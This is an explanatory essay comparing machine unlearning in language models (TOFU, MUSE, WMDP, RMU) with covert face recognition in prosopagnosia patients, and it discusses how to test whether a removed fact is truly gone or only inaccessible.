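# Covert knowledge after machine unlearning: testing whether a fact is gone or only out of reach

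## Losing a fact and losing the way to it

Machine unlearning changes a trained AI model so that it loses chosen knowledge, such as one person's private details or a hazardous laboratory method, and keeps everything else. The usual sign of success is that the model no longer answers questions about the subject. This can happen because the fact is gone, or because the fact is still in the model but the question no longer retrieves it. Since the 1980s, neurologists and psychologists have faced the same uncertainty about people who cannot recognise faces after a brain injury.

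One such person is DY, a sales executive who had a brain haemorrhage in 2001. On a shopping trip, he and his wife went different ways, and when she later came towards him in the street and waited for a greeting, he walked straight past her. Jansari, Miller and colleagues (2015) report in *The man who mistook his neuropsychologist for a popstar* that DY copes with daily life partly by remembering voices and clothing. He evidently kept his knowledge of the people close to him after the haemorrhage, but seeing their faces often doesn't bring it to mind.

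Carmen Montenegro, a novelist who mainly writes historical fiction, is one of 200 fictitious authors that Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) had the language model GPT-4 invent for *TOFU*. A model trained on her biography can name her genre. Suppose someone then makes the model forget her, and it answers the same question with "I do not know". It may have lost the fact, and so resemble a stranger who never met DY's wife, or it may still have the fact but be unable to reach it, like DY in the street. DY's wife can settle the question for him by speaking. To test the model, someone first has to work out what cue would bring back the fact if the model still has it.

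### Prosopagnosia

Prosopagnosia is an impaired ability to recognise people by their faces. It can follow brain damage (the acquired form) or be present from birth or early childhood without any known injury (the developmental form).

Josephs and Josephs (2024), in *Prosopagnosia*, traced 336 patients through Mayo Clinic records, one of whom relied on smell and voice to tell people apart. Written names can work as well as voices. In *Provoked overt recognition in acquired prosopagnosia*, Pitcher, Caulfield and Burton (2024) showed single photographs of ten famous people to Herschel, a British man who had two strokes in 2008. He recognised no photograph of six of them, including King Charles and Paul McCartney. When the researchers later gave him the names in writing, he knew every one and could add biographical details.

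### Machine unlearning

Work on unlearning divides the training data into a forget set, whose content the model should lose, and a retain set, whose content it should keep. The original model trained on both sets. Applying an unlearning method to it produces the unlearned model. The retain-only model trained in the same way as the original but never on the forget set, so it shows how a model behaves when it has not learned that data.

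A perfectly unlearned model would behave exactly like the retain-only one. Lee, Huang and colleagues (2024) point out in *MUSE* that removing the data and retraining from scratch guarantees this, but is too expensive to repeat for every request. Researchers therefore use approximate methods that adjust the original model.

The simplest unlearning method, gradient ascent, reverses ordinary training by raising the model's loss (its error in predicting text) on the forget set, often with a second term that keeps the loss low on the retain set. Preference methods such as negative preference optimisation (NPO) treat the forget-set answers as rejected responses and make them less likely than they were in the original model, with a setting that limits how far the model may drift. Other methods train the model to answer every forget-set question with a version of "I do not know". Representation misdirection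 for unlearning (RMU), described in *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024), changes the model's hidden states, the lists of numbers that its layers pass on for each word or word-piece. It trains the model to move its hidden states on hazardous text towards one fixed random vector while keeping its hidden states on harmless text where they were.

None of these training objectives refers to where the model stores the fact. Three of the four depend on what the model outputs after particular wordings, and RMU's depends on the hidden states at one chosen layer. A model can therefore satisfy any of them with the fact still in its weights. It can also satisfy them by breaking down. Maini and colleagues tried four early methods and found that strong forgetting came with a large loss of general ability. In one of their examples, an unlearned model starts a sentence about an invented author's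 career and ends it by repeating the word "running".

Three benchmarks supply most of the material for such experiments. TOFU, the Task of Fictitious Unlearning, has 20 questions and answers about each of 200 invented authors. A model is trained on all of them and must then forget 1, 5 or 10 per cent. Because this training is a short final round, a retain-only model takes little compute to make, which may help explain why *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) calls TOFU the "de facto testbed" for language models.

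MUSE uses two sets of real text, BBC news articles and the Harry Potter books. Its six criteria check whether the model still repeats the text word for word, answers questions about its content, or shows signs of having been trained on it, whether the model keeps its other abilities, and whether the unlearning method can handle large forget sets and successive removal requests.

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) is a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security. Li and colleagues offer it as a stand-in for knowledge too dangerous to publish. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) uses the papers and documents that come with WMDP as the forget set and Wikipedia text as the retain set.

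### The parts of a language model

Several tests of unlearning reach inside the model, so a few of its parts need names. A language model of the usual kind, a transformer, cuts text into tokens (words and word-pieces) and predicts the next token, over and over. It gives each token a hidden state and passes the hidden states up through a stack of layers. Each layer adds two things to what it receives:

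new hidden state = old hidden state + attention output + MLP output

Attention brings in information from earlier positions in the text. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) works on one position at a time, and Hong, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Fine-Tuning Unlearning in Large Language Models*, follow earlier work in reading it as a memory made of keys and values. A key is a pattern. The better the current hidden state matches it, the larger the coefficient that the key produces. A value is a list of numbers that makes certain words more likely. The MLP adds up its values, each weighted by its coefficient:

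MLP output = m₁v₁ + m₂v₂ + … + mₙvₙ

Here v₁ is the first stored value and m₁ is the coefficient from its key. After the last layer, the model converts the final hidden state into a probability for every possible next token.

In a simplified picture of how a model completes "Carmen Montenegro writes in the genre of", attention in the early layers joins "Carmen" to "Montenegro", the combined hidden state matches a key in a middle layer, and the value behind that key makes the word "historical" more likely. Attention in deeper layers then carries this information to the end of the phrase, where the model predicts the next word. In a real model, many values in several layers probably contribute. The simplified picture still shows how a fact could remain in the weights after it disappears from the answers. If training pushes the coefficient m close to zero, the value v contributes almost nothing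 to the output but is itself unchanged. Hong and colleagues found something close to this when they examined the internals of unlearned models.

### Where the cut can fall

Recognising a person also takes several steps. According to *Apperceptive and Associative Forms of Phonagnosia*, the brain analyses faces and voices separately, and both analyses lead to a shared store of knowledge about people, which gives access to their names. Damage can affect the routes into the store, the store itself, or the route from it to names.

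Patients with more or less all of these patterns exist. Tsantani and Cook (2020), in *Normal recognition of famous voices in developmental prosopagnosia*, tested 22 people who were poor at recognizing famous faces but identified about as many famous voices as the comparison group. This suggests a fault in the route from seeing a face to knowing who the person is. A selective loss of voice recognition also occurs, though according to *Progressive associative phonagnosia* it has been reported less often.

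Damage to the right anterior temporal lobe can look more like damage to stored knowledge than a loss of access to it. *Modality-Specific and Multimodal ‘Associative’ Forms of Face and Voice Recognition Disorders* includes a patient, PV, who complained of trouble with faces but not voices. Tests showed a severe impairment with both and a moderate one with names. Thirteen people whom Josephs and Josephs left out of their series are an example of lost access instead. They had difficulty naming faces but recognised them normally on formal tests.

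Access loss occurs when a route into or out of the store is cut. The information is still there, but that route no longer reaches it. In storage loss, the store itself is destroyed, so no route can reach the information.

In a language model, the way in runs from the wording of a question to a hidden state that matches the right keys. The values store the fact, and the way out runs through the later layers to the words of the answer. A model that has learned to say "I do not know" may have changed only on the way out. RMU may act earlier, since Li and colleagues suggest that it works by distorting hidden states until the later layers can no longer process them. These stages are less distinct than in the account of the brain, because each layer has its own keys and values, and what one layer retrieves helps to match the keys of the next. Damage can therefore be described as "on the way in"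 only relative to a particular layer.

### Four kinds of other route

A direct question asks for the forgotten fact in the plain form that unlearning trained the model not to answer correctly. An indirect test is any test that could reveal the fact even if the model doesn't answer the direct question correctly. Covert knowledge is knowledge that shows only on indirect tests. Applied to a model, the term implies nothing about consciousness. Indirect tests differ in which part of the broken route to the fact they bypass.

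| Other route | In a patient | In a model | Test that uses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A different input | The friend's voice or written name in place of the face | Another wording, another language, a puzzle that needs the fact | Indirect questions |
| A different output from the same input | A skin response in place of a name | Information in the hidden states, or the odds the model gives to true and false answers | Readout (probe) or probability comparison |
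| A replacement for the damaged part | No counterpart | Hidden states from another run or another model | Activation patching |
| Repair by training | Quicker learning of true face–name pairs than of false ones | Quicker learning of the forgotten facts than of new ones | Savings |

Success with a different input is the best evidence that a fact is still stored. Herschel can describe Paul McCartney after reading his name, so he must still have the knowledge and be able to put it into speech. His failure with the face must therefore arise somewhere between seeing it and reaching that knowledge. The same inference would apply to a model that fails a question in English but answers it in Spanish. Failure with the second input is much weaker evidence that the fact is gone, because the same break may block both inputs.

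Another way to test for a hidden fact is to keep the input the same and measure a different output. Some patients who cannot say whose face they see still show a change in skin conductance when the face is familiar, which means that they processed the face to some extent. TOFU includes a mild version of this test for models. Its truth ratio divides the average probability of several false answers by the probability of a reworded true one. A model that never outputs "historical fiction" as Carmen Montenegro's genre, but rates it well above "romance", has kept some information about her genre. A readout goes further and decodes the model's hidden states without relying on its answer.

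Clinicians cannot replace part of a patient's brain with part of another person's, but the equivalent in a model takes only a few lines of code. Activation patching replaces a model's hidden states during a run with those from another run or another model, and the experimenter observes how the output changes. Hidden states from the original model may contain the fact, so a correct answer after the swap does not necessarily mean that the unlearned model still had it. Some experiments therefore put the unlearned model's hidden states into the original model instead.

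Repair by training has a similar problem. A few rounds of training on the forgotten facts will produce correct answers in any model, including one that never knew them. The evidence of remaining knowledge is therefore savings, which means faster learning of something known before than of something new. The retain-only model, given identical training, provides the baseline speed for learning something new.

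### Four claims of removal

A developer who says that a model has forgotten something can mean at least four things, listed here from weakest to strongest.

1. The model is silent when asked directly. It fails the questions that unlearning trained against.
2. No question can reach the fact. Rewording, translation, hints and adversarial prompts all fail too.
3. The fact is absent from the hidden states. A readout recovers no more from the unlearned model than from the retain-only model.
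4. The model relearns the fact no faster than a new one.

A model can meet each claim and fail the next. If it gives the trained refusal to a question in English but answers the same question in Spanish, only the first claim holds. If it refused every wording, the second claim would also hold, but its hidden states might still carry the answer up to the last layers. The third claim can hold without the fourth if a key no longer matches anything. The key's value then never enters a hidden state, so a readout can't detect it. But the value is still in the weights, and a little training on the key could bring it back.

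The order is practical rather than strictly logical. A readout might detect a trace too faint to help with relearning, and such a model would meet the fourth claim but fail the third. The claims also differ in how far evidence can support them. A single successful prompt refutes the second, but no number of failed prompts can prove it.

How strong a claim a developer needs depends on what access people will have to the model. Li and colleagues describe a setting in which outsiders use a model only through a company's interface and can see its output but not its hidden states. The second claim would be enough in that setting. Anyone who downloads a model's weights can train it further, so for an openly released model only the fourth claim offers much protection.

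### The residue score

Raw test scores mislead because a model that doesn't know a fact rarely scores zero. Maini and colleagues used ROUGE, a word-overlap score from 0 to 1, to measure how closely models' answers matched the reference answers on TOFU. Llama-2-7B scored 0.985 after training on the invented authors, but it had scored 0.364 before that training, when it could not have known anything about them. It scored above zero because the questions contain part of their answers and a fluent guess shares many words with the correct answer.

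The residue score corrects for this. It places the unlearned model on a scale where the retain-only model is 0 and the original model is 1:

r = (unlearned − retain-only) / (original − retain-only)

Suppose that an unlearned Llama scores 0.49. Half the knowledge seems to remain. With 0.364 as the baseline, r = (0.49 − 0.364) / (0.985 − 0.364), or about 0.20, so a fifth of the measured difference is left. (The baseline in this example is a model before any TOFU training. A true retain-only model would have trained on the remaining authors and picked up their style of answer, which would probably move the baseline a little.)

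The score can fall below 0, and an unlearned model whose answers shared no words with the truth would get −0.59 on the same figures. A negative score doesn't mean that the model has forgotten more deeply. *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* (2024) reports that several older methods pushed models well below a retrained model on TOFU, and that most of the resulting answers were nonsense. An abnormally poor score, which the MUSE paper calls over-unlearning, is also a privacy leak. If a model predicts a text far worse than comparable unseen text, an outsider can infer that someone tried to remove it.

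The formula also works for measures where a lower number means more knowledge. If the retain-only model needs 100 training steps to reach some target on the forgotten facts, the original model needs none, and the unlearned model needs 20, then r = (20 − 100) / (0 − 100) = 0.8. This puts scores from different tests on one scale. A model with r near 0 on direct questions and 0.8 on relearning meets the first claim of removal but fails the fourth.

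Two 2026 papers use versions of this score. *Measure, Don't Optimize* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies the same formula to a readout of hidden states and also allows values below 0 and above 1. *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (Lee, Kim and Jo, 2026) reverses the scale, with 1 for knowledge erased to the retain-only level and 0 for intact knowledge, and clips values outside that range. TOFU's "forget quality" is the p-value of a statistical test for any difference between the unlearned and retain-only models, so it indicates whether a difference is detectable but not how large it is, which r measures.

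Using r requires the original model to beat the retain-only model by a clear margin on the test, because a small denominator turns noise into large scores. It also requires a retain-only model, which researchers usually don't have for WMDP. The hazardous knowledge comes from the model's main training, so they would have to repeat all of that training without it. Instead they use chance as the baseline, which is 25 per cent for four-choice questions. RMU lowered the score of the model Zephyr-7B on the biosecurity questions from 63.7 to 31.2 per cent, which gives r = 0.16 with this baseline. But a model that had never read the hazardous papers might well score above 25 per cent, because knowing ordinary biology helps to eliminate wrong answers. If it scored 35 per cent, the same result would give r = −0.13.

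## What patients who cannot recognise faces still show they know

The residue score depends on a retain-only model, and patients have no equivalent, because nobody can test DY as he would be if he had never met his wife. Researchers who look for covert knowledge in patients therefore take the baseline from the same patient. They compare the patient's responses to known faces with responses to strangers' faces, or responses to a true name with responses to a false one. A patient who has no information about whose face it is should respond the same way in both conditions, apart from chance variation.

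### Learning true and false names

In 1983, Bruyer and colleagues described a patient who could not recognise familiar faces but learned names for them more easily when the names were correct. In this kind of test, as Farah describes it in *Visual Agnosia* (2004), the patient sees photographs of famous people, each with a name, and tries to learn the pairs over repeated trials. Some pairs are correct and others are false, such as Robert Redford's face with the name "Harrison Ford". The researchers compare how many trials the patient needs to learn the true pairs and the false ones.

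The task is indirect because the patient never has to identify the person. The researchers supply a name with each face, and the patient only has to remember which name came with which face. Guessing would produce as many errors on true pairs as on false ones. So would a preference for certain names, as long as both sets use similar names.

A patient who openly recognised a few of the faces would also learn the true pairs faster. De Haan, Young and Newcombe (1987) ruled this out by using faces that their patient, PH, had already failed to identify. False pairs may also be harder for anyone to learn if the name clearly doesn't suit the face, for example if it belongs to someone of a different sex or age. Swapping the names of Redford and Ford avoids this problem because both are male film stars of roughly the same generation.

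PH had been completely unable to recognise faces since a closed head injury about four years earlier, but he could recognise familiar people by their names. He learned to match faces with their true names better than with false ones, and the same was true of occupations. He also showed covert recognition of people he had met only since the injury, so he had apparently gone on storing new faces without being able to recognise them.

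In *Savings in Relearning Face—Name Associations as Evidence for “Covert Recognition” in Prosopagnosia*, Wallace and Farah (1992) call face–name learning the most widely used test of covert recognition, but they suspect that it can detect the remains of a damaged memory as well as an intact one.

### Skin responses

Skin conducts electricity slightly better when a person sweats, and seeing or hearing something that matters to them can make them sweat more within seconds. Electrodes on the hand detect the change, so the patient doesn't have to answer.

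Bauer (1984) measured a patient's skin response in a guilty knowledge test, a method borrowed from lie detection. In the criminal version, an examiner reads a suspect a list of possible murder weapons and looks for an unusually large skin response to the real one. Bauer showed the patient a face and presented the right name among several decoys. The patient's skin response tended to be largest for the right name, but he did not tend to choose that name aloud.

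This comparison is well controlled because the face, the names and the patient are the same for both measures, and only the output differs. With a list of five names, a skin response unrelated to the face would be largest for the right name on one trial in five, and a patient who guessed aloud would be right equally often. The names could still bias the results, since someone who detests a politician may respond strongly to that politician's name whichever face is shown. A researcher can correct for this by using each name as the right answer for one face and as a decoy for others.

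Tranel and Damasio showed patients faces without names. The two patients in *Knowledge without awareness* (1985) produced frequent and large skin responses to the faces of people they had known and could no longer recognise, but not to strangers' faces. In *Non-conscious face recognition in patients with face agnosia* (1988), all four patients responded more often and more strongly to familiar faces than to unfamiliar ones.

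Guessing can't produce this pattern, because a skin response is not a choice between answers. Generally reactive skin can't produce it either, because it would respond to strangers too. A more serious concern is that the celebrities' photographs may be more striking than the strangers'. Some later experiments address this by using foreign celebrities, unknown to the patient, as the strangers.

Bauer's method reveals more than a comparison of known and unknown faces does. A patient who responds most to the right name must have some link between the face and that particular person, whereas a patient could respond more to known faces in general just because they seem familiar or carry some emotional significance. People can also recognise a face without the skin response, as Tranel and Damasio report of patients with frontal damage in *Double Dissociation between Overt and Covert Face Recognition*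 (1995).

### Faces that interfere with names

PH could still read names and knew whom they belonged to, so De Haan, Young and Newcombe tested whether a face he didn't recognise affected how quickly he classified a name. PH had to decide as quickly as possible whether a printed name belonged to an actor or a politician. On some trials a photograph of a face appeared with the name, and he had to ignore it. People with normal face recognition take longer when the face belongs to someone in the other occupation. Farah reports that PH showed the same interference, even though he was severely impaired at sorting the faces themselves into actors and politicians.

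The question in this task concerns the name, so PH could answer it without looking at the face. If he had guessed, he would have made more errors, but he would have had no reason to slow down specifically on trials where the face and the name disagreed. The researchers repeated the experiment with faces matched for physical appearance across the two occupations, because politicians might look different from actors as a group, and a formal haircut could suggest "politician" even to someone who had never seen the person before. PH still showed interference with the matched faces.

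Young, Hellawell and De Haan (1988) used a similar method to study priming, in which seeing a related face before the name speeds up the decision. Priming and interference both require the face to activate something about the person's occupation or associates. A vague feeling of familiarity would not be enough, because the actors and politicians were all familiar.

PH also did a matching task, judging whether two photographs shown together were of the same person. Like other people, he was faster with familiar faces than with strangers' faces, even though he couldn't name any of the familiar ones. He had this advantage only when he had to compare the faces' internal features, so familiar hairstyles probably don't explain it. The matching task is less informative than the interference task, because PH might find a face easier to match simply from having seen it many times.

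### Bringing a face back into awareness

In the experiments described so far, the patients could not say whose face they were looking at. A few patients did identify faces after researchers changed how they presented them. This effect is called provoked overt recognition, and it is the closest parallel in patient research to rewording a question for an unlearned model.

Sergent and Poncet (1990) were the first to observe this, in a woman they called PV. (Unlike the PV with impaired voice and name recognition mentioned earlier, she had kept detailed knowledge about familiar people.) According to Pitcher and colleagues, PV looked at eight faces at once and could not name any of them. The researchers then told her that all eight had the same profession. She said they were politicians, named seven and gave specific biographical details about the eighth. She told the researchers these were the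 first faces she had recognised in 15 years.

PV could not have named seven of the politicians correctly without information from their faces. The hint narrowed down the possible answers, so she could in principle have guessed some of the names. But even if she had known exactly which eight politicians she was looking at and had assigned their names at random, she would have got only one right on average.

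Her recovery was brief and patchy. In three further sets of eight faces, she named all the actors but none of the singers or television personalities. When she then saw faces from all four sets one at a time, she recognised none, including those she had just named.

*Face processing improvements in prosopagnosia* (DeGutis, Chiu and colleagues, 2014) reports that PH responded to the same method, but improved on only one of six occupational categories. Showing him famous faces repeatedly had not helped. He could name individual faces from the successful category shortly afterwards, but two months later he recognised none of them. Two other patients, PC and ET, also recognised faces in some categories but not others.

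### Herschel's two sessions

PV's cue had been eight people with the same occupation, but Pitcher, Caulfield and Burton showed Herschel six photographs of one person. The first session took place over a video call, four days after the death of Queen Elizabeth II.

Herschel first saw photographs of ten famous people and ten foreign celebrities he was unlikely to know, one at a time for three seconds each. Caulfield reports in *Acquired prosopagnosia and provoked overt face recognition* that Herschel recognised 12 of the 59 photographs of famous people. After a five-minute rest, Herschel saw the photographs of each person together in an array, for as long as he needed. The researchers replaced any photograph he had already recognised with a new one.

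He identified seven of the ten famous people from the arrays. He had recognised four of the seven in at least one single photograph. The other three, King Charles, Paul McCartney and Priti Patel, were among the six people he had not recognised in any single photograph.

Herschel called every foreign celebrity unfamiliar, both in single photographs and in arrays, although someone eager to please might have claimed to know them. The ten comparison participants wrongly claimed to recognise about 5 per cent of them. King Charles may have been an easy guess that week, but it is hard to see why a man looking at six unfamiliar faces would guess Paul McCartney.

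Clothing could have helped Herschel with the photograph of King Charles. The published account describes photographs cropped to remove any visible clothing, but in Caulfield's account Herschel connected Charles's face with the "tweedy" material of his jacket. Caulfield planned to crop more tightly in future. The possible clothing cue weakens one of the three successes but doesn't affect the other two.

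The second session, five weeks later, used the same procedure and then tested the single photographs again. Six of the famous people appeared in both sessions:

| Person | Session 1: single photos recognised | Session 1: array | Session 2: single photos recognised | Session 2: array | Session 2: single photos after the arrays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| King Charles | 0 of 6 | Identified | 2 of 6 | Identified | 2 of 6 |
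| Paul McCartney | 0 of 5 | Identified | 0 of 6 | Identified | 1 of 6 |
| Priti Patel | 0 of 6 | Identified | 0 of 6 | Not identified | 0 of 6 |
| Margaret Thatcher | 5 of 6 | Identified | 1 of 6 | Identified | 2 of 6 |
| Keir Starmer | 2 of 6 | Identified | 5 of 6 | Identified | 2 of 6 |
| Liz Truss | 2 of 6 | Identified | 3 of 6 | Identified | 2 of 6 |

Herschel identified none of the four people who were new in session 2, from either single photographs or arrays. McCartney was therefore the only one of six people in that session whom he recognised from an array. Across both sessions, he recognised the person from an array in 4 of 12 such cases. The arrays did not improve his recognition in general either. In session 2 he recognised 11 of the 60 single photographs before the arrays and 9 after them.

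Herschel's recognition of single photographs varies so much that he might sometimes succeed on a second look without seeing an array. Pitcher and colleagues consider this unlikely, because repeated viewing brought no overall improvement and because he never recognised someone from a single photograph and then failed to recognise them from the array. Caulfield suggests a more direct check, showing the single photographs twice before any array, but neither session included it.

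The gains are too unreliable to help patients in daily life, and DeGutis and colleagues conclude the same about provoked recognition in general. But the gains are still good evidence that something remains stored. Herschel could have recognised Paul McCartney's written name even if he had lost all memory of McCartney's face. When he identified McCartney from photographs alone, though, he must have used some surviving connection between the face and the person. A later failure with the same face doesn't undo that inference, but it does mean that a researcher who tested him only once, with one photograph, could easily have concluded that the connection was gone.

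### Patients who show no covert recognition

Many patients do not show these effects. In *Recognition impairments and face imagery*, Young, Humphreys and colleagues contrast PH with HJA, who has difficulty combining the features of a face into a whole and shows no covert recognition on indirect tests. If a patient's visual system can't produce a usable description of a face, it may be unable to activate the stored memory of that face, even if that memory is intact.

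Patients who cannot recognise faces are unlikely to all perform alike on indirect tests, because their brain damage differs. Barton, Duchaine and Albonico (2024), in *Imagery and perception in acquired prosopagnosia*, compared 23 patients they had studied over some 25 years. Patients with damage limited to the occipitotemporal lobes had trouble perceiving the shape of a face but little or no trouble imagining famous faces. Two patients with anterior temporal damage perceived faces almost normally but were severely impaired at imagining them. An indirect test can work only if the patient perceives the face well enough and has a memory of it that the test can reach. The first group tends to lack adequate perception, and the second tends to lack such a memory.

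The proportion of patients who have covert recognition is unclear. Most of the experiments involve one to four people, and a patient who shows a striking effect is more likely to be written up than one who shows nothing. A positive result from PH establishes that covert recognition can happen, but is little help in estimating how likely it is in another patient.

Whether researchers find covert recognition also depends on which test they use. Bobes, Lopera and colleagues (2004), in *Brain Potentials Reflect Residual Face Processing in a Case of Prosopagnosia*, list several earlier studies that found no covert recognition or found it only on some tests. Their own patient, FE, showed no effect on a semantic task that resembled the priming experiment of Young, Hellawell and De Haan, but his skin responded more to familiar faces than to unfamiliar ones.

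### Familiarity without identity

FE had a head injury in 1983 and spent two weeks in a coma. When he woke, he did not recognise his wife and children by their faces, although he knew their voices. In 1998, at age 69, he recognised one of 50 family photographs and none of eight celebrities.

Bobes and colleagues showed FE pairs of faces, one familiar and one unfamiliar. When they asked which person he recognised, he performed at chance (50 per cent). When they asked which person seemed more trustworthy, or which gave him a vague sense of familiarity, he chose the known person more often. The kind of faces and the two options were the same each time, so the difference came from the question.

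Always choosing the face on the left would score 50 per cent on either question if the familiar face appeared equally often on each side. Some faces may also look trustworthy to everybody, which could bias answers to the trustworthiness question. Kannan and Tree (2026), in *Implicit Extraversion Face–Trait Judgements in Developmental Prosopagnosia*, found that people with lifelong face-recognition problems still formed normal implicit associations between faces and extraversion. A face can therefore influence someone's social judgements even when they don't know whose face it is. A trustworthiness test would reveal memory only if people who had never met FE's family showed no preference for the family's faces in the same photographs.

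FE's brain responses make an explanation based on looks alone less likely. The researchers recorded the P300, an electrical response that typically follows an unusual or significant item by about a third of a second or more. Familiar faces produced it in FE as quickly as in the comparison participants, though it was largest over the central and frontal scalp, which is unusual for a P300. Both his P300 and his skin response were larger for people he had known better, a difference that looks alone would be unlikely to produce.

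FE's responses distinguished people he knew well from strangers, but they did not give him a name, an occupation or a shared memory. Bobes and colleagues suggest that brain structures involved in emotional or social signals may produce this distinction. PH's interference effect and PV's seven names required more specific information. A report that a patient "has covert recognition" could therefore mean anything from a slight advantage in matching a face to full knowledge of the person.

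### People who have never recognised faces normally

Researchers long assumed that people with developmental prosopagnosia, who have never recognised faces normally, could not recognise them covertly either. Covert recognition seemed to depend on memories of faces formed before an injury, and these people might have no such memories. Early results were mixed. Avidan and Behrmann's *Implicit familiarity processing in congenital prosopagnosia* (2008) mentions two patients without clear signs of covert recognition, a third with weak, indirect evidence of it, and a child whose skin responded more to familiar faces than to unfamiliar ones, as happens in people with normal recognition.

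Avidan and Behrmann then tested six adults with lifelong prosopagnosia and no known brain injury. The participants first tried to identify photographs of 56 celebrities, and all six scored well below the comparison group's average. At least several weeks later, they saw pairs of photographs, one after the other for 300 milliseconds each, and had to say whether both showed the same person. The most informative trials used two different photographs of one person, because participants couldn't rely on the images being identical.

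Someone who is inclined to answer "same" will do well on these trials and badly on trials with two different people. The researchers removed the effect of that inclination by calculating a sensitivity score, d′:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The hit rate is the proportion of "same" answers when the two photographs show the same person, and the false-alarm rate is the proportion of "same" answers when they don't. The function z converts each proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve. A participant who says "same" equally often on both types of trial gets a d′ of 0, however often that is.

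The average d′ was 0.8 for strangers, 1.61 for celebrities the participants had failed to identify and 2.34 for those they had identified. For a participant with no bias towards either answer, these values correspond to about 66, 79 and 88 per cent correct. All six participants had a higher d′ for unidentified celebrities than for strangers. Their reaction times were less consistent. Four were faster with the unidentified celebrities, one showed no real difference and one was faster with strangers.

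The researchers also checked that the pairs of celebrity photographs were no more alike than the pairs of strangers. Their method of deciding that a celebrity was unidentified was weaker, because it relied on one photograph of each person in the earlier questionnaire, whereas the matching task used five. Herschel could recognise some photographs of a person and not others. If these participants could too, they may have openly recognised a few of the "unidentified" celebrities during the matching task. Even without that problem, the result would show only that the participants found the faces familiar, not that they had any information about who the people were.

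Bate and Cook (2012), in *Covert Recognition relies on affective valence in developmental prosopagnosia*, found a different result in a man they call WS. His skin response was no larger for famous faces than for unfamiliar ones, but it did vary with how positively or negatively he rated each face. Averaging his responses over all the famous faces could therefore hide covert recognition. He could equally have been reacting to how the faces looked, without any memory of the people.

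*A neural marker of the human face identity familiarity effect* includes JG, another man with lifelong difficulties, who reports trouble recognising his parents and even himself in a mirror. On a two-choice test he matched 47.2 per cent of upright faces correctly, about chance, but 97.2 per cent of upright cars. Electrical recordings from the scalp showed an implicit response to familiar faces in every participant except JG. FE also failed one indirect test but passed others, so JG might still show knowledge of familiar faces on a different one.

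## Whether the patients' knowledge is cut off or damaged

PH took longer to classify a name when a face from the other occupation appeared with it, so some information about that face must have reached his knowledge of people. Researchers explain results like this in two main ways. According to the disconnection account, the patient still recognises faces normally, but the result never reaches awareness. According to the residual-damage account, the injury damaged recognition itself, and the patient retains enough of it to show an effect on an indirect test but not enough to name the face.

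When an unlearned model fails a direct question but passes an indirect test, the fact may likewise be intact but out of reach, or it may be damaged. Anyone who finds another route to an intact fact will recover all of it, but they may recover only part of a damaged one, or a vague preference for the right answer.

### Recognition without awareness

Farah describes a version of the disconnection account that De Haan, Bauer and Greve proposed in 1992. One module in the brain analyses a face and compares it with remembered faces, and a separate system produces conscious awareness. In a patient with covert recognition, the module still finds the right match, but a lesion has cut its connection to the awareness system. The patient has no sense of knowing the face, but the match can still affect how fast he learns or classifies a name.

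Tranel and Damasio proposed instead, in 1988, that the visual memory of the face becomes active as usual but can't activate what other parts of the brain store about the person, such as their voice, name or emotional significance. A complete break between the two would rule out some of the effects it is meant to explain. Their patients' skin responded to familiar faces, which is hard to understand if those faces had lost every link to emotion. PH's interference effect also requires a link from the face to an occupation.

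Bauer avoided the problem with skin responses by proposing that two systems can recognise faces. One supports conscious recognition and is in the lower (ventral) visual areas, and the other produces emotional responses and is in the upper (dorsal) areas. In this account, the injury damages only the ventral system. Bobes and colleagues describe a later variant by Breen, Caine and Coltheart, in which both routes start from the same stored memory of the face and then separate, one leading to knowledge about the person and the other to an emotional response.

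A separate emotional route could explain the results from FE, whose skin and brain responses distinguished people he knew well from strangers but gave him no facts about them. It explains PH's results less well, because an emotional response to a face would not indicate whether the person was an actor or a politician.

### Weakened links between faces and people

Burton, Young and colleagues (1991), in *Understanding covert recognition*, built a computer model of face recognition and found that changing one set of connections made it behave like PH on priming and interference tasks. The model has a separate unit for each thing it stores:

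- A face unit becomes active when any recognisable photograph of one particular face appears.
- A person unit receives activation from that person's face unit and from the unit for their written name. When it is active enough, the person seems familiar.
- A fact unit, such as "actor", has links to everyone the fact applies to.

To imitate PH, Burton and colleagues weakened the links between face units and person units. This could stop recognition while leaving priming in place. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Robert Redford's face normally raises his person unit to 0.8 and that recognition requires 0.5. Halving the link's strength leaves the unit at 0.4, so the model no longer recognises him.

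The 0.4 activation in Redford's person unit still spreads. Redford and Paul Newman share fact units because both are film actors. Suppose a quarter of Redford's activation reaches Newman's person unit through these shared units. Newman's written name then appears and adds 0.1 at each step until his person unit reaches 0.5.

| Face shown before Newman's name | Redford's person unit | Newman's person unit at the start | Steps to recognise Newman's name |
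|---|---|---|---|
| Redford, normal link | 0.8 | 0.2 | 3 |
| Redford, halved link | 0.4 | 0.1 | 4 |
| A stranger | 0 | 0 | 5 |

With the link halved, the model doesn't recognise Redford's face, but it still recognises Newman's name one step sooner after that face than after a stranger's. The model needs no separate system for awareness to produce this result, because the same activation can be too weak to identify Redford and still strong enough to speed up recognition of Newman's name.

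Burton and colleagues also apply the model to two other patients. MS cannot recognise faces and shows no covert recognition, as would happen if almost no activation left the face units. ME is not prosopagnosic but cannot retrieve facts about familiar people, as if the connection between the person units and the fact units were broken.

Pitcher and colleagues group this model with the residual-damage accounts, while Farah calls it a partial disconnection because the face units remain intact. Both descriptions are reasonable. The link between Redford's face unit and his person unit is part of the route to everything the model stores about him, and it is also the only place where the model stores the fact that this face is Redford's. Weakening the link therefore reduces access to the knowledge about Redford and damages the knowledge of whose face it is.

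### Why a hint can restore recognition

PV named seven of the eight politicians from their faces after hearing that they shared a profession. That information should not have helped her if a lesion had completely cut the connection between intact recognition and awareness, because her brain would already have identified all eight and the result still could not have reached awareness. Pitcher and colleagues write that such reports "severely challenged" the disconnection accounts.

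Weakened links explain PV's recovery more easily. In the toy model, each politician's face raises a person unit to 0.4, and all eight person units send some activation to the fact unit "politician". If the hint directs PV's attention to occupations and so strengthens that fact unit, it sends 0.15 back to each person unit, and all eight reach 0.55 and pass the threshold. When she later sees one of the faces among actors and singers, its person unit doesn't receive the extra activation and stays at 0.4.

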